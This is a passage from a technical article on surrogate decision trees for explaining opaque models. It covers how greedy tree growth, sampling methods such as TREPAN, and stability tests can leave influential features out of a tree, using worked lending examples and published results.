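# Surrogate decision trees for opaque models: finding omitted features and checking fidelity

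## What a surrogate tree is and what it can leave out

A surrogate decision tree is a small decision tree that an analyst trains to reproduce the outputs of a more complicated model. The tree is easier to read than the model, so the analyst uses it to draw conclusions about the model. This is useful to lenders. Hall (2018) observed in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* that explanations and the documents built on them are an important and sometimes mandatory part of commercial modelling in financial services. However, a tree can reproduce a model's outputs closely and still omit a feature the model relies on.

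The opaque model, written *f*, is the model to be explained. People with access to it can get its outputs but can't usefully read its workings, perhaps because it adds up hundreds of small formulas or because its owner keeps it secret. The method needs only full control over the model's inputs and a full view of its outputs, which Datta, Sen and Zick call black-box access in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*.

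An ordinary credit model learns from past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. To train a surrogate tree, written *h*, the analyst instead runs a set of cases through the model *f* and trains the tree to predict *f*'s outputs from the same features (the recorded facts about each case, such as income or age). The repayment record is not used. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) notes that the cases may be the ones that trained *f* or different ones. Either way, the tree describes the model's behaviour, including its mistakes, so if *f* wrongly rejects all applicants from one profession, an accurate tree will reject them too.

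### How a tree grows

A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests. Every case starts at the root node, where a test such as "income above 30,000" sends it to one of two nodes below. The case passes through any further tests until it reaches a leaf, a node with no test that gives the tree's output for that case. Decision trees are appealing because a reader can trace exactly which conditions led a case to its leaf.

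The growing procedure is short. Coadou (2022), in *Boosted decision trees*, sets it out for particle physicists, and it runs the same way for loans:

1. Take all the training cases in a node. If a stopping rule applies, make the node a leaf.
2. For each feature, try the possible cut-points and find the one that best separates the outputs.
3. Compare the features' best cuts, and split the node on the winner.
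4. Repeat the procedure in each of the two new nodes, using only the cases that landed there.

A feature can be used for more than one split. The procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split available at each node and never revisits that choice, even if a worse split there would have allowed a better tree later. It works this way because finding the best possible tree is an NP-complete problem, as explained in *Decision Trees*, a manual page for the widely used programming library scikit-learn. Roughly, this means that no known method solves the problem quickly as it grows. Practical algorithms therefore make good local choices, without any guarantee about the tree as a whole.

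"Best separates" needs a number. When the outputs are classes, such as approve and refuse, the usual choice is Gini impurity. If *p*ₖ is the share of a node's cases in class *k*, then

Gini = Σ *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ).

A node's impurity equals the chance that two cases drawn at random from it, with replacement, belong to different classes. It is zero when every case has the same class. With two classes, it peaks at 0.5 when they are evenly mixed. The algorithm scores a split by the node's impurity minus the average impurity of its two children, weighted by each child's share of the cases.

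Suppose a node holds ten applicants, five of whom *f* approved and five of whom it refused. Its impurity is 0.5. One candidate split puts four approvals and one refusal on the left, and one approval and four refusals on the right. Each side has impurity 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the split lowers impurity by 0.18. Another candidate puts two refusals on one side and leaves five approvals and three refusals on the other. The small side has impurity 0, but the large side has impurity of about 0.47 and eight tenths of the weight, so this split lowers impurity by only 0.125. The algorithm takes the first split, and the tree keeps no record of the second.

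When the outputs are numerical scores, the algorithm uses variance instead of Gini impurity. The variance of a node is the average squared distance of its scores from their mean, and the algorithm picks the split that reduces it most, again weighting the children by size. For example, four applicants with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 have a mean of 0.55 and a variance of 0.0925. Separating the two high scores from the two low ones leaves a variance of 0.0025 on each side, a reduction of 0.09. Pairing 0.9 with 0.3 and 0.8 with 0.2 leaves 0.09 on each side, a reduction of only 0.0025. A leaf in such a tree outputs the mean score of its training cases, while a leaf in a classification tree outputs the most common class or the share of each class.

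Without stopping rules, the tree would grow until every leaf held a single case or a set of identical outputs. Analysts therefore cap the depth, set a minimum number of cases per leaf, or reject any split whose improvement falls below a threshold. Coadou warns that such a threshold might block a weak split that would have allowed a strong one just below it. One remedy is pruning, which grows a large tree and then cuts branches back. The scikit-learn version minimises the tree's total error plus a fixed penalty for every leaf, so it keeps a branch only if the branch reduces error by more than the penalty for its added leaves.

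These limits prevent over-fitting, and in a surrogate they also make the tree readable. Because they limit the number of splits, they limit how many features the tree can use. A tree three levels deep has at most seven splits, so at most seven features can appear in it, however many *f* takes as input.

### Fidelity, accuracy and influence

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the opaque model's outputs on a stated set of cases, while accuracy is how closely a model's outputs match the true outcomes. A tree with perfect fidelity to a bad credit model is therefore exactly as inaccurate as that model. The literature uses these terms loosely. *Understanding surrogate explanations* uses both words for agreement with the opaque model. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) measures a classifying tree's fidelity by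 what it calls accuracy, meaning the share of cases on which the tree and the model agree. A reader who sees a surrogate described as "92% accurate" should check whether the tree was compared with the opaque model or with the true outcomes.

Neither quantity concerns which features a model uses. For that the term needed is influence. A feature is influential if changing its value, with all the others held fixed, changes the output of the opaque model for at least some inputs. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give the negative of this a precise form. Compare every pair of inputs *x* and *x*′ that are identical except in feature *j*, and take the largest difference (strictly, the supremum) between their outputs:

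*R*ⱼ = sup |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)|.

If *R*ⱼ is zero, *f* does not depend on feature *j* anywhere, a condition called the global functional null. Any value above zero makes the feature influential in the sense used here. The definition does not account for how common the inputs are, so a feature counts as influential even if it matters only for combinations of values that no real applicant has. This is a reason to check how large an effect is and whom it affects, as well as whether it exists.

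An input can correlate with a system's output even if the system doesn't use it. Datta and colleagues illustrate this with a system that screens applicants for a moving company. Its inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated with each other and with the hiring decision. An analyst finds that the system approves 20% of the women. She replaces the gender on every woman's record with a random value and runs the records again, and the number approved does not change. When she does the same with lifting ability, women's hiring rises by 20%. So the system uses lifting ability and ignores gender. This matters legally because under US discrimination law an employer might defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity, but would find it much harder to defend a preference for men.

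Influence is defined by changing the record that goes into the model, not the person it describes. The definition therefore does not cover whether a steadier job would make someone more likely to repay.

Researchers have sometimes confused observation with intervention. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, traced a problem in a popular family of importance scores to this confusion, and argued that the interventional reading is right when the question is what happens if a feature drops out. "Influence" also has legitimate wider senses. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016) counts a feature as influential if it acts through proxies, which are other inputs from which one could predict it. In that sense, gender may well have influenced the moving company's decisions through lifting ability. Someone investigating unequal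 treatment may want the wider sense, but finding what a surrogate tree has left out requires the narrow one, because the question is which inputs *f* itself responds to.

An omitted feature is an influential feature on which the surrogate tree never splits. Features with no influence on *f* do not count as omitted, because they should be absent from the tree.

### Reading importance from position

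Most people read a surrogate tree from the top down and assume the first features they see matter most to the model. The literature has encouraged this reading. Hall wrote in 2018 that features that appear "high and often" in the tree are assumed to have high importance in the model being explained, and that features directly above or below one another are assumed to be candidates for interaction, where the effect of one depends on the value of the other.

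Hall supported this with a simulation. He generated data from a formula with four active features, added eight noise features, flipped roughly 15% of the labels, and trained a gradient boosting machine (a model that adds up many small trees) on the result. The surrogate tree for that machine prominently displayed the four active features. This is fair evidence that a tree can recover the right features, but it comes from one data set whose answer Hall already knew, and it doesn't show how often a tree fails to recover them. Hall warned that there are "few theoretical guarantees" that the tree represents the model, and told practitioners always to check the error between the two. The check is worth making, but it measures fidelity, and a low error does not show which features the model's outputs depend on.

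H2O.ai, whose product Driverless AI builds predictive models automatically, still teaches in its tutorial *Task 8* that variables higher in a surrogate tree "typically signify greater importance in decision-making". In the tutorial's example, a model of credit-card default, the surrogate first splits on a customer's repayment status in September 2005, and the tutorial concludes that this is likely the pivotal feature. It reports that the tree accounts for 84% of the variation in the model's outputs (an R² of 0.84) and calls the surrogate "somewhat reliable".

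In *Machine Learning Interpretability with H2O Driverless AI*, a longer guide from the same company, Hall, Gill and colleagues (2017; current edition June 2026) interpret a tree for the same kind of model in the same way and add a cross-check. The features in the tree should match those in a separate plot of feature importance. In their example the features largely match, so they judge it "extremely likely" that the timing of the first three payments matters most. This support is weaker than it looks, because the importance plot comes from a random forest, a collection of many trees, trained on the outputs of the same opaque model. The forest is therefore also a surrogate, and if correlated inputs mislead the tree, they may well mislead the forest too.

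The root split is the one that most reduces impurity or variance across all the training cases, so the feature at the top has a strong association with the model's output. Position is a good measure of a feature's importance within the tree itself, and Google's *Variable importances*, a page from its machine-learning course, lists the average depth at which a feature first appears among the standard importance scores for tree models. But the score does not automatically carry over to *f*, because a surrogate is distinct from the model it imitates, as *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) notes. The surrogate's splits reflect association, because they use the features that best predicted the outputs in a particular collection of cases.

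A feature missing from the tree may matter nearly as much as the one at the top. Coadou describes how a variable only slightly worse than another at every split may never be chosen and then rank as irrelevant, an effect known as masking. Readers who have learned that height in the tree indicates importance are unlikely to suspect this. They will tend to infer that an absent feature has no importance, though few authors state that inference outright.

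### A lending model with a known formula

An invented example makes it possible to check such readings against the truth. A lender's opaque model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.5 × (no missed payments) + 0.4 × (steady job) + 0.1 × (savings).

Each feature is 1 if true of the applicant and 0 if not, and each is true of half the applicants. Payment record and job agree for 90% of applicants. Out of 1,000 people, 450 have both a clean payment record and a steady job, 450 have neither, 50 have only the clean record, and 50 have only the steady job. Savings are independent of the other features. The lender's files also record home ownership, which the formula doesn't use. Half the applicants own a home. Home ownership agrees with the payment record for 80% of applicants and is related to the job only through the payment record.

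An analyst who could see only the files and the scores might first compare average scores. Of 500 home owners, 400 have no missed payments and 370 have a steady job, so their average score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.746. The same calculation gives 0.254 for non-owners. The table compares that gap, and the corresponding gaps for the other features, with the change in score when the analyst switches only one feature from 0 to 1.

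| Feature | Gap in average score, applicants with it against those without | Change in score when it alone switches from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Steady job | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| Home ownership | 0.49 | 0 |
| Savings | 0.10 | 0.1 |

Home ownership has nearly five times the association that savings have, but no influence. Payments and job are almost equal in the first column because most people with a clean record also have a steady job, so comparing averages for either feature picks up the effects of both. In the second column, job has an influence of 0.4 for every applicant. If a surrogate tree for this model never split on job, a reader who concluded that job had no influence would miss an effect equal to four tenths of the scale.

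## Building the tree: which cases to query, how many, and how deep

The cases the analyst runs through *f* affect which features the surrogate tree uses, because each split depends on the cases in its node.

### Real cases

The easiest cases to get are the ones that trained *f*. They are realistic, and anyone with the same file can rebuild the tree. However, a model often fits its training cases more closely than new ones, so its outputs on them may not show how it will treat new applicants. Fresh cases, such as last month's applications, avoid this problem, though the analyst should hold some back to measure fidelity.

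It also matters who picks the cases. Suppose the lender in the running example supplies a file containing only the 900 applicants whose payment and job columns match. The formula then reduces to 0.9 × (no missed payments) + 0.1 × (savings), so a tree that splits on payments and savings could copy every score exactly without using the job. This can happen unintentionally, because a file of past customers would look the same if the lender had only lent to people with both a clean payment record and a job, or neither. An independent checker, such as an auditor, can choose the cases herself and include the 100 applicants who have one without the other, but she needs suitable records and permission to run them through the model.

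Deeper nodes also contain fewer real cases. If every split halves a set of 1,000 cases, a node five levels below the root holds about 31 of them, and a few unusual applicants can determine which feature it splits on. The analyst can avoid this by inventing more applicants and querying *f* on them.

### Synthetic cases and TREPAN

The simplest way to invent a case is to draw each feature separately from its own distribution, ignoring correlations. In the lending example, splitting the 1,000 real applicants on payments at the root reduces the variance of the scores by 0.168, splitting on job by 0.160, and splitting on home ownership, which the formula ignores, by 0.061. With independent draws, the reductions are 0.0625, 0.04 and 0, so home ownership no longer appears to matter, and payments and job are easier to tell apart. The drawback is that half of the invented applicants have a clean record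 without a steady job or the reverse, compared with a tenth of real ones, so half of the cases that shape the tree are of a kind the lender rarely sees.

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used independent draws in TREPAN, an algorithm from the mid-1990s for explaining neural networks. It adds invented cases wherever the real ones are too few:

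1. Run the training cases through the network and label each with the class that the network gives it.
2. Choose which leaf to split next. Each leaf's priority is the share of cases that reach it, multiplied by the share of those on which tree and network disagree. A leaf with 40% of the cases and 10% disagreement has priority 0.04. A leaf with 10% of the cases and 50% disagreement has priority 0.05, so it goes first.
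3. Count the training cases at that node. If there are fewer than a set minimum (1,000 in the experiments), invent the rest. Each invented case must satisfy every test on the path from the root, such as "income above 30,000". Within those limits, draw each value from that feature's distribution in the training data.
4. Query the network about the invented cases, and find the best single-feature split on the real and invented cases together.
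5. Try to improve the split by adding conditions to it, which gives a test such as "at least two of these three are true".
6. At each new node, query further cases to check whether nearly all belong to one class. If so, make the node a leaf.
7. Stop when the tree reaches a set size, which was 15 splits in the experiments.

Each test in step 5 combines several features at one node, so a tree with 15 splits can use more than 15 features, but each test takes longer to read.

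Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, an ordinary tree-growing algorithm that learned from the true outcomes. All figures are percentages of test cases.

| Data set | Network's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 81.8 | 71.0 | 94.1 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 87.6 | 84.4 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 91.4 | 90.3 | 92.4 |
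| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 90.8 | 89.2 | 95.9 |

The TREPAN trees were also small, averaging between 9 and 12 splits, whereas C4.5 used 155 on the protein data. On the promoter data, the TREPAN tree matched the true labels slightly more often than it matched the network. The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of the extra queries, because C4.5 was trained without the network's labels or the invented cases, and either difference could explain TREPAN's advantage.

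### Sampling inside a node

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, kept some of the correlation between features that TREPAN discards. They first fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training inputs, which describes the data as overlapping clusters, each with its own average and spread for every feature. Features are independent within a cluster but can be correlated overall. If one cluster holds applicants with clean records and steady jobs and another holds applicants with neither, most applicants sampled from the mixture will have both or neither.

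The next problem is to draw cases that reach a particular node. The tests on the path to a node confine each feature *i* to a range from *s*ᵢ to *t*ᵢ, where either end may be infinite. The algorithm works out how much of each cluster lies inside those ranges. If cluster *j* has overall weight φⱼ, and feature *i* has mean μⱼᵢ and standard deviation σⱼᵢ in it, the cluster's weight at the node is proportional to

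φⱼ × ∏ᵢ [Φ((*t*ᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − Φ((*s*ᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ)],

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. For example, if the only test is "income above 30,000", a cluster whose incomes centre on 30,000 keeps half its weight. The algorithm picks a cluster at random according to these weights, then draws each feature from the part of that cluster's bell curve inside the permitted range. Every case it draws therefore reaches the node.

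An older method, the "born-again" tree of Breiman and Shang, draws cases from the whole population and throws away those that don't reach the node. If one case in 500 reaches a node, collecting 1,000 usable cases takes about 500,000 draws.

The algorithm queries *f* on the sampled cases, computes how much each possible split would reduce Gini impurity, and expands the leaf whose best split reduces it most, giving more weight to leaves that more cases reach. Bastani and colleagues prove that as the sample at each node grows, the tree approaches the one that the same greedy procedure would build from unlimited data. This guarantee covers sampling error, but it doesn't ensure that the tree uses every influential feature, because the limiting tree is still greedy, has a fixed size, and depends on the mixture that generated the cases.

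In 12 combinations of data set and model, their trees had higher fidelity than trees from CART, the standard algorithm, which uses only the cases it is given. Some gains were tiny. On F₁, a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, their tree for a forest diagnosing skin disease scored 0.970, compared with 0.967 for CART's. The largest F₁ gain, from 0.818 to 0.900, was for a forest trained on only 97 prostate-cancer cases. It makes sense that inventing cases helps most when the data set is small.

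Bastani and colleagues also measured how much the tree changes from one run to the next. They built ten trees for the same model of diabetes risk and counted nodes in corresponding positions as matching only if they tested the same feature at the same threshold. With 2,000 samples per node, an average of 52% of nodes matched, compared with 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples per node, the figures were 67% and 25%. If an analyst builds only one tree, some features may therefore be missing from it only because of the particular samples drawn.

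### Copying labels or scores

Many models compute a score and then apply a cut-off to reach a decision. The tree can copy either the score or the decision. Copying decisions makes sense when the decision rather than the score affects people, and it is the only option if the model's owner releases only decisions. TREPAN copies decisions (class labels). The method of Bastani and colleagues does the same for classifiers, but it also works for numerical outputs.

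Labels contain less information than scores. Suppose the lender approves every applicant with a score above 0.5. Applicants with missed payments score at most 0.5, so the lender refuses all of them. The lender approves applicants with a clean record, except for the 25 who have neither a steady job nor savings. A tree with one split, on payments, therefore matches the lender's decision for 975 of the 1,000 applicants. Switching the job alone changes everybody's score by 0.4, but it changes the decision only for the 250 applicants who have a clean record and no savings. Scores, when available, are therefore better for finding omitted features, because each query shows the size of an effect as well as whether it changes the decision.

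### How large the tree may grow

Small trees are easier to read, but people can understand moderately large ones. Bastani and colleagues gave 46 graduate students a 31-node tree (15 splits and 16 leaves) and a shorter list of if-then rules for the same diabetes model. On one question that required working out which conditions applied to certain patients, 91% answered correctly from the tree and 65% from the list. The students had machine-learning training, so a loan officer or a judge might do worse.

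A larger tree can also show effects confined to one group. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the diabetes tree predicted low risk for those who also had unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor, who might already have advised them on diabetes. None of the features in that part of the tree were among the top 40 by overall importance in the model. A tree of two or three levels would probably have missed this pattern, and a tight depth limit can leave out influential features altogether.

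At some depth, further splits may only copy noise that *f* picked up from its training data. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, devised a stopping test for when *f* is a random forest. They draw ten cases within a node and test whether the forest's predictions for them differ by more than training on a different sample would explain. To steady the result, they repeat this with ten sets of cases and average the p-values. A large p-value suggests that further splits would describe noise. In a simulation with 500 data sets and one real split, the test supported that split in all but three data sets and never supported another.

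On their real data, the surrogate trees reached the maximum depth before the p-values became large, so the forests still had structure that the surrogate trees did not show. An outside analyst usually couldn't run this test because it requires each forest tree's individual prediction and a record of which cases trained that tree, and she sees only *f*'s outputs.

### How many cases a split needs

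When two splits are almost equally good, a change in the sample can reverse their ranking, and every split below them may then change too. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, attribute this instability to the many models that predict about equally well but have very different structures. An analyst building a surrogate can query *f* for more data instead of being limited to the real outcomes already recorded. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep adding cases at a node until the same split would probably be chosen again on a fresh sample.

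The method makes new cases by adding small random changes to real ones, so the new cases stay close to the data. Deeper in the tree, it starts only from the real cases that reached the node and checks that each altered case would still reach that node. It considers only splits at thresholds midway between neighbouring values in those real cases. It then queries *f* for its class probabilities and compares the splits.

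Call the leading split's reduction in Gini impurity its gain, and let *d* be the leader's gain minus a rival's. (The paper works with the impurity left after the split, which only reverses the sign.) With *n* cases, the measured difference *d̂* approximately follows a normal distribution around the true difference:

*d̂* ~ N(*d*, σ²/*n*),

where the analyst estimates σ² from the same cases. A second sample of the same size would produce its own error, so the gap between the two samples' estimates has variance 2σ²/*n*. The estimated probability that the second sample would favour the rival is therefore

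*p* = 1 − Φ(*d̂*√*n* / (√2 σ)).

There are usually many rivals, so Zhou and colleagues compute *p* for each and add the results. The chance that at least one rival wins can't exceed this sum. If three rivals have *p*-values of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.005, the sum is 0.045, so the leader passes at a limit α of 0.05. The sum tends to overstate the risk because many rivals are nearly identical, such as cuts at incomes of 30,000 and 30,100. To limit this, the procedure first drops rivals that are clearly worse.

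If the leader fails, the same formula gives the number of cases to try next. Let *Z*ₚ be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *p*. Since *Z*ₚ grows with the square root of the number of cases, the new sample size is

*n*′ = *n*(*Z*α/*Z*ₚ)².

For example, suppose *p* is 0.20 with 1,000 cases and α is 0.05. *Z*ₚ is then 0.842 and *Z*α is 1.645. Their ratio is 1.954, which squares to 3.82, so the test requires about 3,800 cases. If *p* were 0.40, it would require about 42,000. The estimate is noisy, so the analyst may have to repeat the step several times. Near-ties can require very large samples, so the procedure has a cap. When it reaches the cap, it accepts the current leader without the assurance that the test was meant to give.

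### The depression-screening and COMPAS trees

Zhou and colleagues applied this to a forest that diagnosed severe depression from an 88-question survey of 836 people. They rebuilt the tree 100 times, allowing up to 500,000 invented cases per split and setting α at 0.1. This produced six different trees, one of which appeared 86 times. For comparison, they built another 100 trees using one fixed set of invented cases for each tree, nine times the size of the training data, and all 100 were different.

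The two methods did not differ significantly in how well they matched the forest, so an analyst who checked only fidelity would not have known that the fixed-sample tree would change completely on the next run. In this experiment, greater stability required more queries but did not significantly reduce fidelity. By contrast, Bertsimas and Digalakis trained trees on real medical data and gave up an average of 4.6% of predictive power for a 38% improvement in stability.

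The depression tree needs at most five answers from any patient and reportedly keeps 90% consistency with the forest. A tree five levels deep has at most 31 splits, so it must leave out at least 57 of the 88 questions. Repeating the procedure would confirm which questions the tree leaves out, but not whether the forest uses them.

Their other example used records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica released after investigating COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending. The opaque model was a forest the researchers trained to predict reoffending, so the tree doesn't explain COMPAS itself. The paper lists 15 splits. Seven use the number of prior offences, six use age, one uses sex and one uses race. None uses juvenile record or type of charge.

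The race split is on the fourth level, at a node with 918 defendants. The stopping test gives it a p-value of 0.015, which is evidence that the forest's predictions vary within that node. The test doesn't show whether race would be chosen again if the tree were rebuilt, and the paper gives no count of repeated trees for this data. A reader who wanted to know whether the forest used race would be relying on one split of unknown stability.

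Across the eight data sets whose trees were rebuilt repeatedly, including the depression data, the most common tree appeared between 13 and 86 times in 100. The counts can be low partly because α applies to each split separately. If each of 31 splits has a 95% chance of recurring, and the chances are independent, the whole tree recurs only about 20% of the time. Two trees with the same features also count as different if a single threshold differs.

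The test covers only the randomness of the invented cases. Zhou and colleagues did not examine whether a forest retrained on another sample would lead to a different tree. A stable tree can also still omit features. In the lending example, payments scores 0.168 at the root and job scores 0.160, so with enough cases drawn from that population, the tree would always split on payments first. If the analyst allowed only one split, every rebuilt tree would omit the job.

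### Counting which feature wins

Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, measure the stability of each split by repeating it about 100 times. Each time, they draw a fresh set of invented cases at the node and record the best split. First-level stability is how often each feature is chosen, and second-level stability is how the threshold varies when a given feature is chosen. The tree then uses the most frequently chosen feature and that feature's most frequent threshold.

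Separating the choice of feature from the choice of threshold helps in studying omissions. If income wins all 100 times with thresholds between 29,000 and 31,000, the exact threshold is uncertain but the feature isn't. If payments wins 83 times and job 17, the final tree shows only payments, but the tally records that job was a competitive alternative.

The choice of split provably settles on a single answer as the sample grows if there is one best split, the search is greedy, and the invented cases are spread uniformly over the range of the data. The estimated error in the threshold is roughly 1/*n*. However, the proof for numerical features treats *f* as a function of one feature, with the others averaged out. At a real node the other features still vary and add scatter, so that rate looks optimistic for most models.

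Repeating every split 100 times takes a lot of computation, so Lu and Lee do it only for the upper splits, which they intend people to read. Below these, an ordinary algorithm grows large sub-trees to improve the predictions. To decide how many splits to display, they calculate each one's share of the tree's total reduction in impurity or variance, and can stop when the displayed splits account for, say, 70%. This hybrid design can mislead readers, because the reported performance is that of the whole tree, and a feature missing from the displayed part may still affect predictions through splits further down.

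The simulation used a function of two features. The choice of feature was the same every time at eight of the displayed tree's nine splits, and 97% of the time at the other. This is an easy test of first-level stability, since there were only two features to choose from.

They also built trees for two opaque models of Boston house prices, a random forest and a support vector machine, using 506 observations. On test data, the forest's tree had an average squared error of 14.9, compared with 10.9 for the forest itself and 24.9 for an ordinary tree. These figures measure accuracy, not fidelity. The three most important features in the forest's tree were the share of lower-status residents, the number of rooms and air pollution. In the support vector machine's tree, crime replaced pollution in the top three. The displayed splits accounted for 74.5% of the reduction in the forest's tree but only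 26.3% in the support vector machine's, so most of the second tree's explanation was in sub-trees that readers weren't expected to examine.

Uniform sampling also produced branches without any real houses. The support vector machine's tree had two, which the paper advises leaving out. It suggests that 60,000 invented cases per split are generally enough with fewer than 20 numerical features, and that larger problems may need more efficient sampling. Finding omitted features also requires checking which splits real cases support, since a feature might be chosen for a split only because of how *f* treats combinations that never occur.

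### What to record

Another analyst can rebuild the tree only if she knows the choices behind it. The record should include:

- **The model:** its version, the dates of the queries, and whether the tree copied labels or scores, with any cut-off.
- **The features offered to the tree:** including any that the analyst removed, grouped into bands or recoded. A feature that was never on offer could not have won a split.
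- **The real cases:** where they came from, who chose them, and which ones the analyst held back.
- **The invented cases:** the method and settings that generated them, and the random seed (the number that lets a computer repeat the same draws). Saving the cases themselves with *f*'s outputs is safer, because the owner may later change or withdraw the model.
- **The growing procedure:** the software version, the splitting measure, the candidate thresholds, and the limits on depth, leaf size and improvement, along with any pruning.
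- **The evidence at each split:** the number of real and invented cases, the closest rivals and their gains, and whether the procedure stopped at its cap.
- **The repeated runs:** how many trees the analyst built, how often each feature appeared, and how she chose the one she published.
- **The complete tree:** including any sub-trees left out of the diagram.

The record should also state what counts as the same tree. Bertsimas and Digalakis distinguish comparing two trees' predictions from comparing their structures, and their measure treats trees as identical if they contain the same set of paths, even when the splits come in a different order. For finding omitted features, it is most useful to simply compare which features each tree uses. Two trees may omit the same features despite having different thresholds, or omit different features despite making nearly identical predictions.

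## How influential features drop out of the tree

More cases make a tree more stable, but they don't guarantee that every influential feature appears in it. The algorithm may choose a correlated feature at every split instead, or the tree may reach its size limit before the feature is used. Some features have an effect that shows only in combination with another feature, and some affect the model's output for only a few people. These causes leave different traces in the tree and its rejected splits, so an analyst who has recorded both can often work out why a feature is missing.

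### Masking by a correlated feature

In the lending example, the scores of the 1,000 applicants have a variance of 0.185. A split on payments removes 90.9% of this variance and a split on the job removes 86.5%, so the tree splits on payments at the root. If the analyst allows only one split, the tree gives everyone with a clean record a score of 0.91 and everyone else 0.09. The job doesn't appear in the tree, although switching it changes the model's score for any applicant by 0.4.

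The contest is close because each feature gets credit for some of the other's effect. Let *a* be the amount that a clean record adds to the score, *b* the amount that a steady job adds, and ρ the correlation between the two. Since each is true of half the applicants, the gap in average score between applicants with and without it is

*a* + ρ*b* for payments, and *b* + ρ*a* for the job.

Here ρ is 0.8, which gives the gaps of 0.82 and 0.80 in the earlier table. The gaps differ by (*a* − *b*)(1 − ρ), so a stronger correlation brings them closer together.

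Once the tree has split on payments, much less variance is left for the job to explain. The remaining variance due to the job is *b*²(1 − ρ²)/4 = 0.0144, half of it in each branch. Splitting one branch on the job would remove 0.0072, or 3.9% of the root variance, so a rule that requires a 5% improvement would reject the split in both branches. If the analyst allows both splits, the tree explains 98.6% of the variance, and the rest is due to savings.

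Each job split explains 85% of the variance that remains within its branch, but only 3.9% of the variance at the root, which is the comparison the rule uses. If payments and job agreed for 99% of applicants instead of 90%, each job split would add only 0.4%, and even a 1% rule would exclude it, although the job would still add 0.4 to the score.

Leo Breiman and colleagues described this effect, called masking, in the 1984 book that introduced CART. As Louppe recounts in *Understanding Random Forests* (2014), they noted that if the analyst removes the winning feature and grows a new tree, the masked feature may appear prominently, and the new tree may be nearly as good. The lending tree behaves this way. Without the payments column, it splits on the job and still explains 86.5% of the variance. Coadou points out that masking doesn't harm a tree's predictions and only causes trouble for people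 who want to learn from its structure. This makes it a problem for surrogates, which people use for that purpose.

Louppe gives an extreme case in which one feature completely determines the output and another is a slightly noisy copy of it. In trees that pick the feature for each split at random, the two get nearly equal importance scores. Trees that pick the best feature always split on the original at the root, which leaves nothing to explain, so the copy scores exactly zero. The same pattern would appear if an opaque model used only the original, and a surrogate would then be right to leave out the copy. A score of zero is therefore not enough to tell whether a feature is masked or unused by the model.

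Exact duplicates are worse, because the software has to choose between them arbitrarily. Monthly and annual income, for example, put applicants in the same order, so they offer identical splits. The tree may show annual income even if the model uses only monthly income.

Louppe also measured masking on a problem with a known answer, identifying a digit from the seven lights of a calculator display. The lower-left and upper-left lights each divide the ten digits into groups of six and four, which gives 0.97 bits of information. The middle light divides them seven to three and gives 0.88 bits, about nine tenths as much. When the algorithm compared all seven lights at every node, it always put one of the two left-hand lights at the root. The middle light's importance was 0.41 in these trees, compared with 0.54 in trees that chose lights at random, while the lower-left light's was 0.84, compared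 with 0.66.

Random forests weaken masking because each node considers only a random selection of the features, so job can be chosen when payments isn't in the selection. Louppe shows that this doesn't eliminate masking, and *Generalizing Gain Penalization for Feature Selection in Tree-based Models* (2020) notes that it persists in forests that penalise new features in order to use fewer of them. There, a new feature has to bring a larger improvement than one already in use, so a feature that correlates with an earlier choice is less likely to be chosen. A weak feature that happens to be chosen early also has an unfair advantage over stronger ones.

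A feature that the model doesn't use can even hide the ones that it does. Suppose another lender's score is the fraction of three checks that an applicant passes. The checks are independent, and half the applicants pass each one. The file also contains a "preferred customer" mark, which staff give to anyone who passes at least two checks and which the model doesn't use. A split on the mark explains 75% of the variance, while a split on any one check explains 33%. After the tree has split on the mark, the best further split in each branch explains only another 1.4%. With a 5% rule, the tree stops there, showing one feature with no influence and omitting all three that determine the score.

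To look for masking, the analyst can start with the rejected splits at each node. A rejected split whose gain is close to that of the chosen split is a warning sign. She can then remove the chosen feature and grow the tree again. If the rejected feature takes its place and fidelity barely falls, the tree could have used either one. This doesn't prove that the model uses the rejected feature, but it does mean that the feature's absence from the first tree is no evidence that the model ignores it. In the preferred-customer example, none of the three checks has a gain close to the mark's, but removing the mark still exposes the problem. The new tree splits on all three checks, passes the 5% rule at every split, and explains all of the variance. Removing a feature can improve the tree because the greedy procedure never revises its root split.

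### A limit on size

A feature can also drop out when no other feature in the file correlates with it. Suppose a model approves every applicant who has both sufficient income (40% of all applicants) and low debts (70%), and rejects the rest. The two conditions are independent, so the model approves 28% of applicants, and the Gini impurity at the root is 0.403.

If the tree splits on income, the model refuses everyone on the insufficient-income side, so that side has no impurity. The other side holds 40% of the applicants. The model approves 70% of them, so the impurity there is 0.42, and the impurity after the split is 0.4 × 0.42 = 0.168. If the tree splits on debts instead, the low-debt side holds 70% of the applicants, of whom the model approves 40%. The impurity after that split is 0.7 × 0.48 = 0.336, twice as much as after the income split, so the tree chooses income.

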